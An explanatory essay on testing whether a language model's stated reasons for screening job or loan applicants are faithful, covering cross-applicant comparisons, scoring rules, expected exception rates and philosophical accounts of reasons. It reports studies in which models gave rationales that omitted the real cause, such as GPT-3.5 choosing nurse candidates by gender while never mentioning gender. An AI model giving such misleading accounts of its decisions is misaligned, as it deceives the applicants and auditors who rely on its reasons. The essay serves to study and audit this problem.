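# Testing a language model's stated reasons across applicants when its decisions weigh many factors

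## What does it mean to check a model's stated reason by comparing applicants?

A large language model can screen applications for a job, a loan or a university place. It reads each application, returns a decision or a score, and usually adds a *rationale*, a sentence or two in ordinary language giving the reason for its decision about that applicant. A recruiter may have to use the rationale to defend a rejection, and an applicant may want to contest the rejection, so it matters whether the rationale describes what produced the decision. If the rationale cites a weakness, one way to check it is to look at how the same model treated other applicants with that weakness.

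The practice is easiest to see in hiring. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, reported in *Key findings* (2026) that employers use automated tools to score and rank candidates from CVs and written applications, mostly before any person has dealt with the candidate directly. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that roughly 90% of employers use AI tools to filter and rank applicants, though they qualify it with "allegedly". They also suspect that many organisations use general-purpose language models without adapting them, but business secrecy makes this hard to confirm.

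*Humanless Resources?*, an early 2026 investigation by the campaign group Privacy International, tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, the second of which used OpenAI's models. Both produced a match score and a written summary. Talenteria scored one test candidate for a legal post 7 out of 10, and its summary cited less than three years of relevant experience, where a higher score required seven. Neither platform disclosed how it weighted anything, so a reader of that summary could not tell how much the missing years had lowered the score.

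### Faithful, as opposed to correct, fair or persuasive

A rationale is *faithful* if it reports the factors that drove the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a faithful interpretation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, measure faithfulness by comparing the factors that a model's explanations imply were influential with the factors that had a causal effect on its answers. A factor has a causal effect if changing it, while holding everything else in the question fixed, shifts the distribution of the model's answers.

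A model can meet this definition even when it makes a bad decision, such as rejecting the best applicant in the pool, as long as it reports exactly why it did so. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a test of faithfulness should never rely on human-supplied right answers, because an explanation of a wrong prediction can be just as faithful as an explanation of a right one. Castleman and colleagues instead measure whether a screener picks the better-qualified candidate, which they call validity. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 96% of the unequal pairs they built, but that result doesn't show whether any reason the model might have given for those choices was the real one.

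Faithfulness is also separate from fairness. If a model rejects a woman because she is a woman and gives that as its reason, the reason is faithful but the decision is indefensible. A model can make a fair decision and still give an invented reason for it.

Persuasiveness, which Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility, is the property of an explanation most likely to fool a reader. They imagine a system that highlights words in its input as an "explanation". It highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system than without it, because sensible-looking highlights would signal a right answer, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its output. They worry that a judge who reads a reoffending prediction with a convincing explanation will take the explanation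 for the model's reasoning.

A stated reason can also be true of the applicant and still be unfaithful. If a model rejects someone for "limited experience", that person may really have limited experience, but this may have had nothing to do with the rejection.

### Leaving out a cause, and citing an idle one

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways an explanation can fail. An explanation is *incomplete* if it omits a factor that influenced the answer and *unsound* if it cites one that did not, and it can be both. In the paper's notation, an input $x$ contains a set of concepts $C(x)$, and an explanation $E$ credits a subset of them, $\mathrm{cr}(E)$. The explanation is complete if no concept outside $\mathrm{cr}(E)$ has a causal effect on the answer, and sound if every concept inside $\mathrm{cr}(E)$ has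 one.

The standard illustration of incompleteness comes from Matton and colleagues. They asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse: a 54-year-old man, highly intelligent and compassionate, or a 26-year-old woman who enjoys helping people and solves problems well. Over 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations mentioned traits or skills in 85% of cases, age in 62%, and gender never. When the researchers swapped only the genders, the model chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender.

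Changing either candidate from a man to a woman raised that candidate's chance of selection by 44 percentage points (from 26% to 70% for one, and from 30% to 74% for the other). Giving the woman one candidate's age and traits instead of the other's changed her chance by only 4 points, which is well within the noise for 100 trials. The explanations were therefore incomplete, but the swap doesn't show that the skills and age they cited had no effect. Age might have favoured one candidate and skills the other, with the two effects roughly cancelling. To show that a cited factor had no effect, researchers would have to vary it on its own.

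When an auditor compares applicants, the charge that matters is unsoundness. If the model cites limited experience as its reason for rejecting an applicant, the auditor checks whether limited experience affected the decision. Rastogi (2026) poses this question in the title of *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, though his candidates are possible answers to quiz-style questions, not people. Even if the auditor shows that limited experience had no effect, the true cause remains unknown.

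### Ana, Ben and the argument

Suppose a model scores each applicant from 0 to 10 on three *criteria*, meaning features on which the decision is supposed to depend: skill, experience and writing. It combines them as

$$\text{score} = 0.5 \times \text{skill} + 0.3 \times \text{experience} + 0.2 \times \text{writing}$$

and accepts anyone who reaches a *cutoff*, here an overall score of 6.

| Applicant | Skill | Experience | Writing | Score | Decision |
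|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 3 | 8 | 3.0 + 0.9 + 1.6 = 5.5 | Reject |
| Ben | 9 | 3 | 6 | 4.5 + 0.9 + 1.2 = 6.6 | Accept |

The model tells Ana that it rejected her for limited experience. An auditor can see both applications, both decisions and the reason given to Ana, but not the formula. The auditor notices Ben and reasons as follows.

1. The model rejected Ana and gave limited experience as the reason.
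2. Ben has the same experience as Ana.
3. The model accepted Ben.
4. So limited experience was not the real reason for rejecting Ana.

A *cross-applicant consistency test* checks whether a model that gives a reason against one applicant also holds it against others to whom it applies. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, imagine a rejected loan applicant protesting, "That other person also satisfied the rule but he wasn't denied a loan".

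The test is practical for auditors because it needs only a file of applications, decisions and rationales. They don't have to inspect the model's internals or run it again. Matton and colleagues also treat the model as opaque, but their method requires sending it many newly edited questions. Auditors can compare Ana with Ben from records alone, even after the vendor has replaced the system. For example, by the time Privacy International published, Talenteria had already moved from a GPT-4-generation model to GPT-5 and warned that some of the results might not reflect the current product.

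In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) audited four language models on 210 resumes and found that decisions often diverged from the justifications offered for them. They add that even where the two agree, the agreement would not establish that an explanation represents the model's internal computation. A model could produce consistent rationales that had no part in its decisions.

Random variation in scores also complicates this check. When Privacy International submitted the same human-written CV to identical listings for the legal post, Talenteria's scores ranged from 5.5 to 7.23. With a threshold of 6, which the group set in a later phase of its tests, the same CV could be accepted or rejected. Any weakness in it would then appear in both an accepted and a rejected application, and we could learn nothing about that weakness in particular from the mismatch. The Ana and Ben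 example avoids this problem by assuming that the same profile always gets the same score.

### The hidden premise

Steps 1 to 3 are true of Ana and Ben. They don't entail step 4. To get there the auditor needs something further:

> If limited experience was the reason for rejecting Ana, then the model rejects every applicant whose experience is as limited as hers.

With this premise, the argument is valid. If limited experience was the reason, the model should also have rejected Ben. It accepted him, so limited experience was not the reason. The premise is that a stated reason is a *rule* that applies to everyone who fits it, and an auditor who infers unfaithfulness directly from Ben's acceptance assumes this. But we can't tell from the stated reason alone whether "limited experience" was meant as a rule or only as one factor against Ana, weighed with everything else in her application.

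Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) state the same requirement explicitly in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* and call it *sufficiency*. In their example, if a classifier labels one landscape photograph "savannah" because it contains a zebra, then every other photograph with a zebra should also be labeled "savannah", even if the classifier explains some of those labels by pointing to a baobab tree. They use "consistency" for a weaker requirement, that cases with the same explanation should get the same label. Ben is a counterexample to sufficiency but not to consistency, because the model never gave "limited experience" as its reason for accepting him.

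Dasgupta and colleagues do not treat sufficiency as all or nothing, however. For a decision $f(x)$ with a stated reason, they define it as

$$m^s(x) = \Pr\big(f(x') = f(x)\big),$$

where $x'$ is a case drawn at random from those to which the reason applies. Suppose 20 applicants have experience of 3 or below and the model rejects 17 of them. The sufficiency of Ana's rationale is then 17/20, or 0.85. Ben is one of the three exceptions. His existence proves that the figure is below 1, which is a good deal less than proving that experience was irrelevant.

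The figure also depends on who applies. If highly skilled beginners are rare, "limited experience" will look nearly sufficient. If a popular training scheme leads many of them to apply, it will look much less sufficient, even though the model decides in the same way. Dasgupta and colleagues accept this dependence as part of the measure, and remark that an explanation of an animal recogniser can reasonably ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia. The dependence is awkward for an auditor who wants to judge whether the model was honest about Ana, because the result partly reflects who else applied.

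Other researchers link explanations to further cases more loosely. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) records a common assumption that a model should reason similarly about similar prompts. This is reasonable, but it does not clearly apply to Ana and Ben, who match on one criterion but differ by three points on skill. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), an ideal explanation also reveals how the model reasons on inputs the reader has not seen. But besides "same decision" and "different decision", that framework includes a third response, which the numbered argument leaves out: the reader may be unable to infer anything about the new case. A sensible person who knew only that the model had rejected Ana for limited experience, and then saw Ben's 9 for skill, might well give that response.

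The weakest link between a stated reason and decisions about other applicants is probably also the most defensible. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, hold that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. They had predictor models guess how 18 language models would answer 7,000 slightly altered questions, with and without seeing the original explanation. Explanations eliminated between 11% and 37% of the errors that the predictors made without them. But in roughly 5–15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation. By this standard, the reason given for rejecting Ana should make the rejection of similar applicants easier to predict, but it need not guarantee every rejection, so a single counterexample such as Ben cannot refute it.

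Chen and colleagues produced reasons that do satisfy the strict premise for credit decisions, using an algorithm that searches about 10,000 past applications for a rule without exceptions. One result was, in effect, that the model rated as high risk all 700 people with an external risk estimate of 63 or below and a revolving balance of at least 73% of their credit limit. No applicant covered by that rule can point to an earlier one who met it and fared better. But in a companion study of the same data, even the shortest rules without exceptions needed 2.9 features on average, while Ana's rationale has one. Chen and colleagues also call these rules summaries, because they describe patterns in the model's predictions and do not explain its computations, so a reason can hold for every applicant on file without having driven the decision about any of them.

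## Why can a consistent decision-maker accept one applicant and reject another with the same weakness?

Limited experience really did cost Ana the job, even though the model accepted Ben with no more of it.

### Strength elsewhere

If Ana's experience rises from 3 to 5 and nothing else in her application changes, her score goes up by 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, from 5.5 to 6.1, and the model accepts her. The stated reason was therefore true.

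Ben loses exactly as many points for his experience as Ana does. But his skill is three points higher, which is worth 1.5, and his writing is two points lower, which costs 0.4. He finishes 1.1 ahead of her and clears the cutoff. This is how a *compensatory rule* works: strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another. Everyone with the weakness loses the points, but only some of them end up below the cutoff because of it. (Ana would also have reached 6 with a skill of 7, so "not quite enough skill" would have been an equally true reason.)

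Something similar happens in real screeners. Roy and colleagues took a resume for a backend software engineer and removed the evidence for three required qualifications. The mean score from one model, MiniMax-M3, fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but when they asked the model for a plain yes or no, it shortlisted both versions every time. The cutoff that best matched its scores to its yes-or-no answers was 53, and both mean scores were above it. An applicant who started at 60 and lost the same 12.5 points would have fallen below the cutoff.

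Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, measured how much each weakness lowers a freelancer's score. They asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate, out of 10, how likely invented freelancers were to be hired for invented projects, across 172,800 combinations. A weighted sum of the attributes accounted for 90% of the variation in the scores. Too little experience lowered the score by 2.25 points, having no reputation on the platform by 1.2, a distant skill set by 0.7, and wanting remote work on an on-site project by 0.5. A freelancer whose only weakness is too little experience therefore loses 2.25 points and scores higher than an experienced one with the other three weaknesses, who loses 2.4. A freelancer with too little experience and no reputation loses 3.45. If the client rejects that person for insufficient experience, the reason may well be true, even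 though the client may well have accepted someone just as inexperienced.

### Floors

The formula can also include a *floor*, a minimum on one criterion that no other strength can make up for. In this example, the model rejects anyone whose experience is below 3. A third applicant, Dee, has 9 for skill, 2 for experience and 9 for writing. Her score is 4.5 + 0.6 + 1.8 = 6.9, which is higher than Ben's, but the model rejects her because her experience is below the floor.

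Ana's experience score of 3 meets the minimum, but her total is still too low. "Limited experience" can therefore be the right reason to give both women, even though Dee was rejected for falling below the minimum and Ana for losing too many points.

A rule with a minimum on every criterion is called *conjunctive*. The psychologist Hillel Einhorn proposed it in 1970 as an alternative to the weighted sum. Ogilvie (1978), in *Situational Influences on Nonlinear Information Processing*, illustrates it with airline pilots, whose intelligence cannot make up for bad eyesight. Einhorn approximated the rule with a smooth formula,

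$$\log Y = \sum_i b_i \log X_i,$$

where $Y$ is the overall judgment, the $X_i$ are the criteria and the $b_i$ are their weights. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the criteria together, so one very low value drags down the whole product. With the weights from the example (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2), Ben gets 6.0 and Dee 5.7, although the weighted sum put Dee ahead. A decision-maker can therefore behave as if there were a floor without having written one down.

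Some screening rubrics combine minimum requirements with points. Rupsa Roy (2026) built one for *CreateScore*, a system in which language models check CVs against a data science job. Five years of relevant experience is worth 10 of the 30 points and is also a minimum requirement, while four other criteria are worth 5 points each. An applicant with four years of experience who meets all the other criteria scores 20 points, and one with five years who meets only one of the others scores 15, but only the second applicant meets the minimum.

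A floor can be hard to tell from a steep penalty. Hoffmann and colleagues found that exceeding the experience requirement added only 0.07 points, while falling short of it subtracted 2.25, which looks rather like a floor. But they tested only 1, 5 and 9 years against a requirement of 5, so the loss could come all at once below five years or build up gradually.

### Wording that is coarser than the decision

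In ordinary speech, "limited experience" describes Dee's 2 and Ben's 3 equally well, so if Dee finds out about Ben, she has the same complaint as Ana. But in Dee's case, the mismatch comes entirely from the wording. If the rationale had said "experience below 3", neither Ben nor anyone else would have been a counterexample.

Describing Ana's experience more precisely would not fix the reason given for her rejection, because Ben has exactly as much experience as she does. The reason needs a second condition. An applicant with a skill of 6 or less and an experience of 3 or less scores at most 3.0 + 0.9 + 2.0 = 5.9, even with perfect writing. Every applicant with both "modest skill and limited experience" is therefore rejected, though neither weakness is always enough on its own. The rationale mentioned only Ana's experience.

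Adding enough conditions to a reason will always eliminate its exceptions. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals*, a 2022 paper, starts from the trivial case, a reason that lists every feature of the applicant and so applies only to people with an identical file. Such a reason has no counterexamples, but it explains little. Peng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining with Greater Support*, note that in large datasets a short reason without exceptions often covers few people or does not exist at all. They propose accepting a reason that holds in, say, 85% of the cases it fits, and stating the percentage. The usual one-phrase rationale covers many people and has an unknown number of exceptions.

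The auditor and the model may also differ on which applicants have the weakness. Rupsa Roy's rubric gives full credit when a CV only implies that a requirement is met. Of the 79 CVs credited with cloud-platform experience, 60 only implied it. An auditor who looks for an explicit statement would count all 60 as lacking the experience, and an applicant rejected for "no cloud experience" could point to any of the 60 who was accepted.

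### A weakness that counts only for some applicants

In an *interaction*, the effect of one criterion depends on the level of another. Suppose the model no longer has a floor and counts experience only when skill is below 8. When skill is 8 or higher, it awards the full 3 points for experience, however little the applicant has. Ana still scores 5.5 and would still be accepted if her experience were 5. Ben now gets the full 3 points for experience and scores 4.5 + 3.0 + 1.2 = 8.7.

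This is easy to confuse with compensation, because the model accepts Ben and rejects Ana either way. The two differ if Ben's experience falls to zero. Under the plain weighted sum, he would score 5.7 and the model would reject him, so his experience counted and his skill had outweighed the shortage. With the interaction, his score would stay at 8.7 and the model would still accept him. An employer could defend this policy by arguing that very skilled people learn the job quickly.

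Interactions can also involve factors that should have no bearing on experience. In the freelancer study, the penalty for too little experience was 0.071 points smaller for men with Arabic names and 0.066 points smaller for people with a bachelor's degree instead of a master's. It was larger when the client was a big firm or the contract was remote. These effects are real but small (0.071 is about 3% of the 2.25-point penalty). Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a random forest, which can capture interactions of any shape, and it explained 93% of the variation, compared with 90% for the weighted sum. At least for that model and prompt, an interaction is probably the less likely explanation for a mismatch.

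### Cutoffs that move

So far the cutoff has stayed at 6, but an employer often has a set number of places to fill rather than a fixed pass mark. If there is one place and Ben is in the pool, Ana has to beat 6.6. An experience score of 5 is no longer enough. She needs 7, which brings her total to 6.7. In a weaker batch where nobody else gets above 5.4, the model accepts her as she is. An auditor who pools the two batches will find an accepted applicant and a rejected one with identical files, even though the weights never changed.

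*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) uses a cutoff of this kind. It counts a candidate as selected if a model's score for them is at or above that model's median score, so the cutoff depends on who else is in the dataset.

The cutoff can also change when an employer changes models. In the audit by Roy and colleagues, the cutoff score that best matched each model's yes-or-no decisions was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra, and 73 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. A score of 60 corresponds to a yes from the first two and a no from the others. Even DeepSeek's best cutoff agreed with its decisions only 78% of the time (averaging accuracy on the yeses and the noes), so no single cutoff reproduces them all.

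The weights may change with the task. When Hoffmann and colleagues had Gemini rank freelancers in groups of three, skill became by far the most influential attribute and experience counted for much less than in individual scoring. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, describe people doing something similar, switching decision rules as the number of options or the time pressure changes. If the model scored Ana on her own but ranked Ben against two others, the auditor is comparing two policies, and a mismatch between them is weak evidence about whether either rationale is honest.

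### How many mismatches a faithful model produces

It is possible to calculate how often this should happen. Suppose that each criterion follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with the same spread, that the criteria are independent of each other, and that the model adds them up with fixed weights and accepts the top half of the pool. For criterion $i$, let

$$r = \frac{w_i}{\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + \dots + w_m^2}},$$

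the criterion's weight divided by the length of the weight vector. This is also the correlation between the criterion and the total score. Among applicants who are below average on the criterion, the share that the model accepts is

$$2\left(\frac{1}{4} - \frac{\arcsin r}{2\pi}\right).$$

The formula has a geometric meaning. Independent bell curves with equal spread form a round cloud of applicants. One line through the centre of the cloud separates below-average from above-average applicants on the criterion, and another separates the accepted from the rejected. Accepted applicants who are below average on the criterion fill one wedge between the lines. The cosine of the wedge's angle is $r$, and because the cloud is round, the share is this angle divided by 180 degrees. With three equal weights, $r$ is 0.577, the angle is 54.7 degrees and the share is 30%.

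| Pool and rule (equal weights) | Accepted, among those below average on one criterion |
|---|---|
| Three independent criteria, half accepted | 30% |
| Five independent criteria, half accepted | 35% |
| Ten independent criteria, half accepted | 40% |
| Three independent criteria, 20% accepted | 7% |
| Three independent criteria, 10% accepted | 2% |
| Three criteria with pairwise correlation 0.5, half accepted | 20% |
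| Three criteria with pairwise correlation −0.2, half accepted | 35% |

In a pool of 1,000 with three equally weighted criteria, about 500 applicants are below average on experience. The model accepts 152 of them and rejects 348. If it gives below-average experience as the reason for each of those rejections, an auditor can assemble about 53,000 apparently contradictory pairs (348 × 152), even though the model applied a single rule without error. A raw count of inconsistencies is therefore close to meaningless without a baseline like this for comparison.

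A lower acceptance rate makes the exceptions much rarer but doesn't eliminate them. If the model accepts 10% of the same pool, about 12 of the accepted applicants are below average on experience, and each of the 488 below-average applicants it rejects can cite all 12 as exceptions. A stricter definition of the weakness also leaves exceptions. When the model accepts half the pool, it still accepts 12% of the applicants in the bottom tenth for experience.

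Correlation between the criteria affects the share through $r$. When skill and experience go together, people short of one have less of the other to compensate with, so the share falls. When a training scheme fills the pool with skilled beginners, as in the earlier example, the correlation can turn negative and the share rises.

Criteria with small weights produce the most exceptions. Under Ana's formula, if the three criteria vary equally across the pool and the model accepts half the applicants, it accepts 20% of those below average on skill, 34% of those below average on experience and 39% of those below average on writing. An auditor who ranked the rationales by their number of counterexamples would suspect "weak writing" first, even if every rationale was faithful. The sufficiency of "below-average experience", as Dasgupta and colleagues use the term, would be 66%, well below the 85%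 that Peng and colleagues use as an example.

If a criterion has no weight, the model accepts 50% of the applicants who are below average on it, the same rate as for everyone else, compared with 30% if it is one of three equally weighted criteria. So if an auditor picks one person at random from those below average on experience and finds that the model accepted them, this is slight evidence that experience had no weight, favoring that explanation over three equal weights by 50 to 30. An auditor who searches the whole pool for such a person learns nothing by finding one, because there would be plenty of them in either case.

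### The same two decisions under other rules

Besides compensatory and conjunctive rules, the literature on judgment describes *disjunctive* and *lexicographic* rules. A decision-maker using a disjunctive rule accepts any applicant who is outstanding on at least one criterion, regardless of the others. One using a lexicographic rule compares applicants on the most important criterion and turns to the next only to break a tie. It is easy to write a version of each rule that rejects Ana and accepts Ben.

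| Rule | Version | Ana | Ben | Ana with an experience of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensatory | Weighted sum, cutoff 6 | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Conjunctive | At least 7 for skill, 3 for experience and 5 for writing | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Disjunctive | At least 9 on any one criterion | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Lexicographic | One place, to the highest skill; experience breaks ties | Reject | Accept | Reject |

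"Limited experience" is a good explanation of Ana's rejection only if the model was weighing the factors against each other. Under the conjunctive rule in the table, the auditor's argument from the previous section holds. Ben passed the minimum for experience with a 3, so Ana passed it too, and she failed the minimum for skill. Under the lexicographic rule she also lost on skill, and no amount of experience would have changed that. The disjunctive rule would have accepted her with a 9 for experience, but also with a 9 for writing.

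That is usually a fair assumption for human judges. In Ogilvie's experiments, people rated 40 job applicants on six pieces of information, and a weighted sum generally described their ratings better than a conjunctive rule did. However, Ogilvie reports that in Einhorn's own studies the conjunctive rule did better for students choosing between jobs and about as well for academics choosing graduate students. *Compensatory versus noncompensatory models for predicting consumer preferences* (Dieckmann, Dippold and Dietrich, 2009) found that lexicographic rules were better at predicting the preferences of a considerable minority of consumers. Ding, Gaskin and Hauser (2009) describe shoppers who use minimum requirements to eliminate most products and then weigh up the rest, which is much like a gate followed by points.

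A good fit to past decisions also doesn't show which rule produced them. Kohli and Jedidi (2005), in *Probabilistic Subset Conjunction*, study rules that accept anything satisfactory on at least some number of criteria. The checklist rule "at least two out of three" is the same as a sum with equal weights and a cutoff of 2. They also fitted a checklist and a weighted sum to 569 breast tumours, and the two matched the diagnoses about equally well. But for one combination of cell features, the weighted sum gave a 0.16% chance of cancer and the checklist gave a chance above 50%. No tumour in the data had that combination, so there was no way to tell from the data which was right.

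The auditor of Ana's rationale is in much the same position. A second model might look only at skill, accept anyone with 7 or more, and write "limited experience" for every rejected applicant whose experience is below 5. It would reject Ana, accept Ben and give Ana the same sentence as before. Ben's skill would not have made up for his experience, because this model never considers experience, but nothing in the file would rule out that explanation. The possibility of compensation therefore keeps the auditor from using the mismatch to prove the rationale unfaithful, but it is not evidence that the model compensated. The two models make different decisions only when Ana's experience is 5, where the first accepts her and the second still rejects her for limited skill, whatever rationale it gives.

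## What does giving a reason in one case commit the decision-maker to in others?

The auditor's case against Ana's rationale assumes that a stated reason applies to everyone who fits it. Lawyers and moral philosophers have defended similar views, but the commitment they describe is usually weaker than the one the auditor needs.

### A reason is broader than the decision it supports

Schauer (2009), in *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, observes that a reason is almost always more general than the decision it supports. A man who says he has an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that he carries one whenever rain is forecast. Likewise, when California's Supreme Court ruled that the sand pile under which a boy had died was not an "attractive nuisance", it gave reasons that covered sand piles in general.

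People who hear a reason therefore expect it to apply in later cases. Schauer imagines telling a friend that he gives to Oxfam because it feeds starving children in Africa. The friend asks whether he will also give to another charity that does this. Schauer owes the friend an answer, which might be that the charities differ in some other way or that he has run out of money. In hiring, the equivalent answers would be that Ben had more skill or that the positions had been filled by the time Ana applied.

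Schauer compares giving a reason to making a promise, because other people rely on both. He calls the resulting commitment *prima facie*, meaning it holds unless something defeats it. A doctor who prescribes a statin for high cholesterol has a reason to prescribe one in every similar case, but other reasons may sometimes outweigh it. On this account, Ben's acceptance shifts the burden of argument without breaking the commitment that came with Ana's rationale. Someone now has to point to what made the difference, and Ben's 9 for skill is enough. Formal models of precedent try to make this shift in burden exact.

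The auditor's suspicion still has some basis. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the US Supreme Court refused to uphold racially restrictive property agreements, reasoning that private discrimination becomes state action when the state enforces it. The Court then declined to apply that reason to wills, trusts and trespass claims, though it seemed to cover them. Schauer explains that when people call a decision "unprincipled", they typically mean that the court gave a reason it was unwilling to follow later, which suggests that it never took the reason very seriously. But the Court avoided its own reason in a series of cases. A single case like Ben's, where the applicant has an obvious advantage in skill, is much weaker evidence.

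Breaking a commitment is also different from misreporting a cause. Schauer notes that judges often choose an outcome first and look for legal support afterwards, so a written opinion may justify a ruling without describing how the judge reached it. The reason still binds the court in later cases. An employer who accepts Ben despite the reason it gave Ana may owe her an explanation, even if that reason was faithful.

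### Relevant differences

Under the moral philosopher R. M. Hare's related principle of *universalizability*, anyone who judges two cases differently must accept that there is some relevant difference between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* gives his example of a chain of debts. A owes money to B, who owes money to C, and the law lets creditors put their debtors in prison. If B decides that he ought to imprison A, he accepts a principle under which C ought to imprison B. A difference in their circumstances might count as relevant, but the mere fact that B is B and not A never does.

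Hare also separated two properties of principles that people often confuse. A principle is *universal* if it refers to no particular individual, and *general* if it covers a wide class of cases. "Always give true evidence on oath" is just as universal as "always tell the truth", but it is less general. "Reject anyone with 6 for skill, 3 for experience and 8 for writing" is also universal, although Ana may be the only person it ever applies to. A model would violate universalizability if it rejected Ana and accepted someone else with exactly her scores for the same vacancy, but not if it rejected Ana and accepted Ben, provided that skill is relevant.

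Nearly any two applicants differ in some general feature, however, even if it is only the length of their surnames. Hare excluded artificial distinctions by asking whether the speaker could sincerely accept the principle from every position, including that of the debtor in his example. This test is of little use with a screening model, because the model is never in an applicant's position. The employer's list of criteria, which includes skill, must instead determine which differences count.

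### Dancy's holism

Jonathan Dancy, a prominent critic of moral principles, replies to this tradition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* by distinguishing two ways to understand a principle such as "don't break your promises". It can be *absolute*, meaning that every act of promise-breaking is wrong overall, or *contributory*, meaning that breaking a promise always counts against an act but other features may still make the act right. The auditor assumes that "limited experience" works as an absolute principle, but in a weighted sum it is contributory.

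Dancy thinks we can do without both kinds. His main argument is *holism about reasons*, the doctrine that a feature that is a reason for something in one case may be no reason, or even a reason against it, in another. Normally, if something looks red to me, that is a reason to believe it is red. But if I know I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue. In that case the ordinary reason is absent rather than outweighed.

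A hiring example shows how this can happen. Suppose a small firm wants a bookkeeper, and an applicant has only one year of experience. This short record is a drawback because the firm uses an old accounting system that few people know. With standard software, a year would be plenty. In Dancy's terms, the old system is an *enabler*, a fact that makes another fact count as a reason. A second applicant also has one year of experience, but she gained it as a temp at this firm, using the old system. Her temp job is a *disabler*, so her short record doesn't count against her at all. If nobody at the firm can teach the system, a short record counts for more (an *intensifier*). If the retiring bookkeeper has agreed to stay on for three months, it counts for less (an *attenuator*). If the firm receives a grant for taking on newcomers, a short record may even count in an applicant's favour.

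Most of these facts are about the vacancy, so they are the same for everyone who applies. Only the temp job differs between applicants. An auditor comparing applicants for a single vacancy can therefore look for enablers and disablers only in the applicants' files.

Dancy writes that all sides accept that we can judge two cases differently only if they differ in some relevant way. They disagree about what the judge must be able to supply. A defender of principles might ask for a principle that separates the cases, while Dancy might ask only for a reason, and some people would let the judge say that there is a difference without knowing what it is. "She already knows our system" would satisfy Dancy as a reason for choosing one bookkeeper over another.

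### Replies to Dancy

One reply is that the stated reason was incomplete, and that the real reason against the first bookkeeper was "one year of experience, and none of it with our system", which never applied to the temp. Dancy objects that this confuses a reason with a guarantee. If I promised to do something and nobody forced me to promise, the promise is a reason to do it, and the absence of force only allows the promise to be a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) notes another worry, that if reasons are large bundles of facts, the same reason will seldom occur twice. If a rationale included every condition, an auditor would have hardly any other applicants to compare.

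Other critics accept holism but deny that it threatens principles. According to the same entry, how enablers and disablers work may itself follow rules. The model in the previous section that counts experience only when skill is below 8 behaves as holism allows, yet its whole policy fits in one line. Dancy replies that holism would make any such principles "cosmic accidents". That may be a fair point about morality. But a screening model is a finite program, so some exact rule connects applications to its scores (or to the probability of each score), though a rule with billions of parameters doesn't help Ana.

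Schroeder (2008), in *holism, weight, and undercutting*, goes further and argues that claims about reasons behave holistically *because* they are general. A list of white swans, however long, can't guarantee that all swans are white, since there may be a black one elsewhere. Similarly, a claim about what someone ought to do concerns the balance of all the reasons, and one more reason might tip it. Ana's experience score alone can't settle her result either, because the result depends on her total, which follows an exact formula.

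Schroeder extends this to individual reasons with the story of Tom Grabit. You see Tom leave the library, pull a book from under his shirt and scurry off, which is a good reason to believe that he stole it. If Tom has an identical twin, many philosophers judge that what you saw is no longer a reason. But concluding that Tom is the thief would be a worse mistake if he were one of three identical siblings than if he were one of two, so the evidence must keep some weight in the twin case. Schroeder's explanation is that calling something a reason usually implies that it is a fairly weighty one, so we tend to deny that weak reasons are reasons at all. A recruiter who remarks that Ben's inexperience "wasn't an issue" might mean that it didn't lower his score, or that it lowered his score by 2.1 points and he had plenty to spare.

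In *Ethics without reasons?* (2007), Roger Crisp objects mainly to *strong* holism, which rules out reasons that always count the same way, rather than *weak* holism, which allows some. He argues that certain principles are hard to see as anything but invariant, such as the principle that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an act. He also objects that Dancy relies on common-sense morality without justifying it, and that a plausible particularism built on strong holism would end up close to the view it opposes. In *Crisp's 'Ethics Without Reasons?'* (2007), Harcourt replies on Dancy's behalf but concedes that Dancy's leading formulation of holism conflicts with invariant reasons, and proposes a better one.

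Crisp's most useful objection for judging rationales is that the reasons in Dancy's examples are not *ultimate*. The bookkeeping firm cares about years of experience only because it wants to avoid mistakes in its accounts, and a short record normally makes mistakes more likely. Expected mistakes may count equally against every applicant, while a short record counts only when it predicts them. So if an auditor finds that a short record lowered Ana's score but not Ben's, the model may still have applied the same concern about mistakes to both of them.

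### Two things "holistic" can mean

An employer that calls its screening "holistic" may mean that it uses a compensatory rule with fixed weights, or that the weights change from one applicant to the next. Dancy's holism involves changing weights. He rejects the fixed weighted sum, which he calls the "kitchen scale" model, as a picture of how reasons work.

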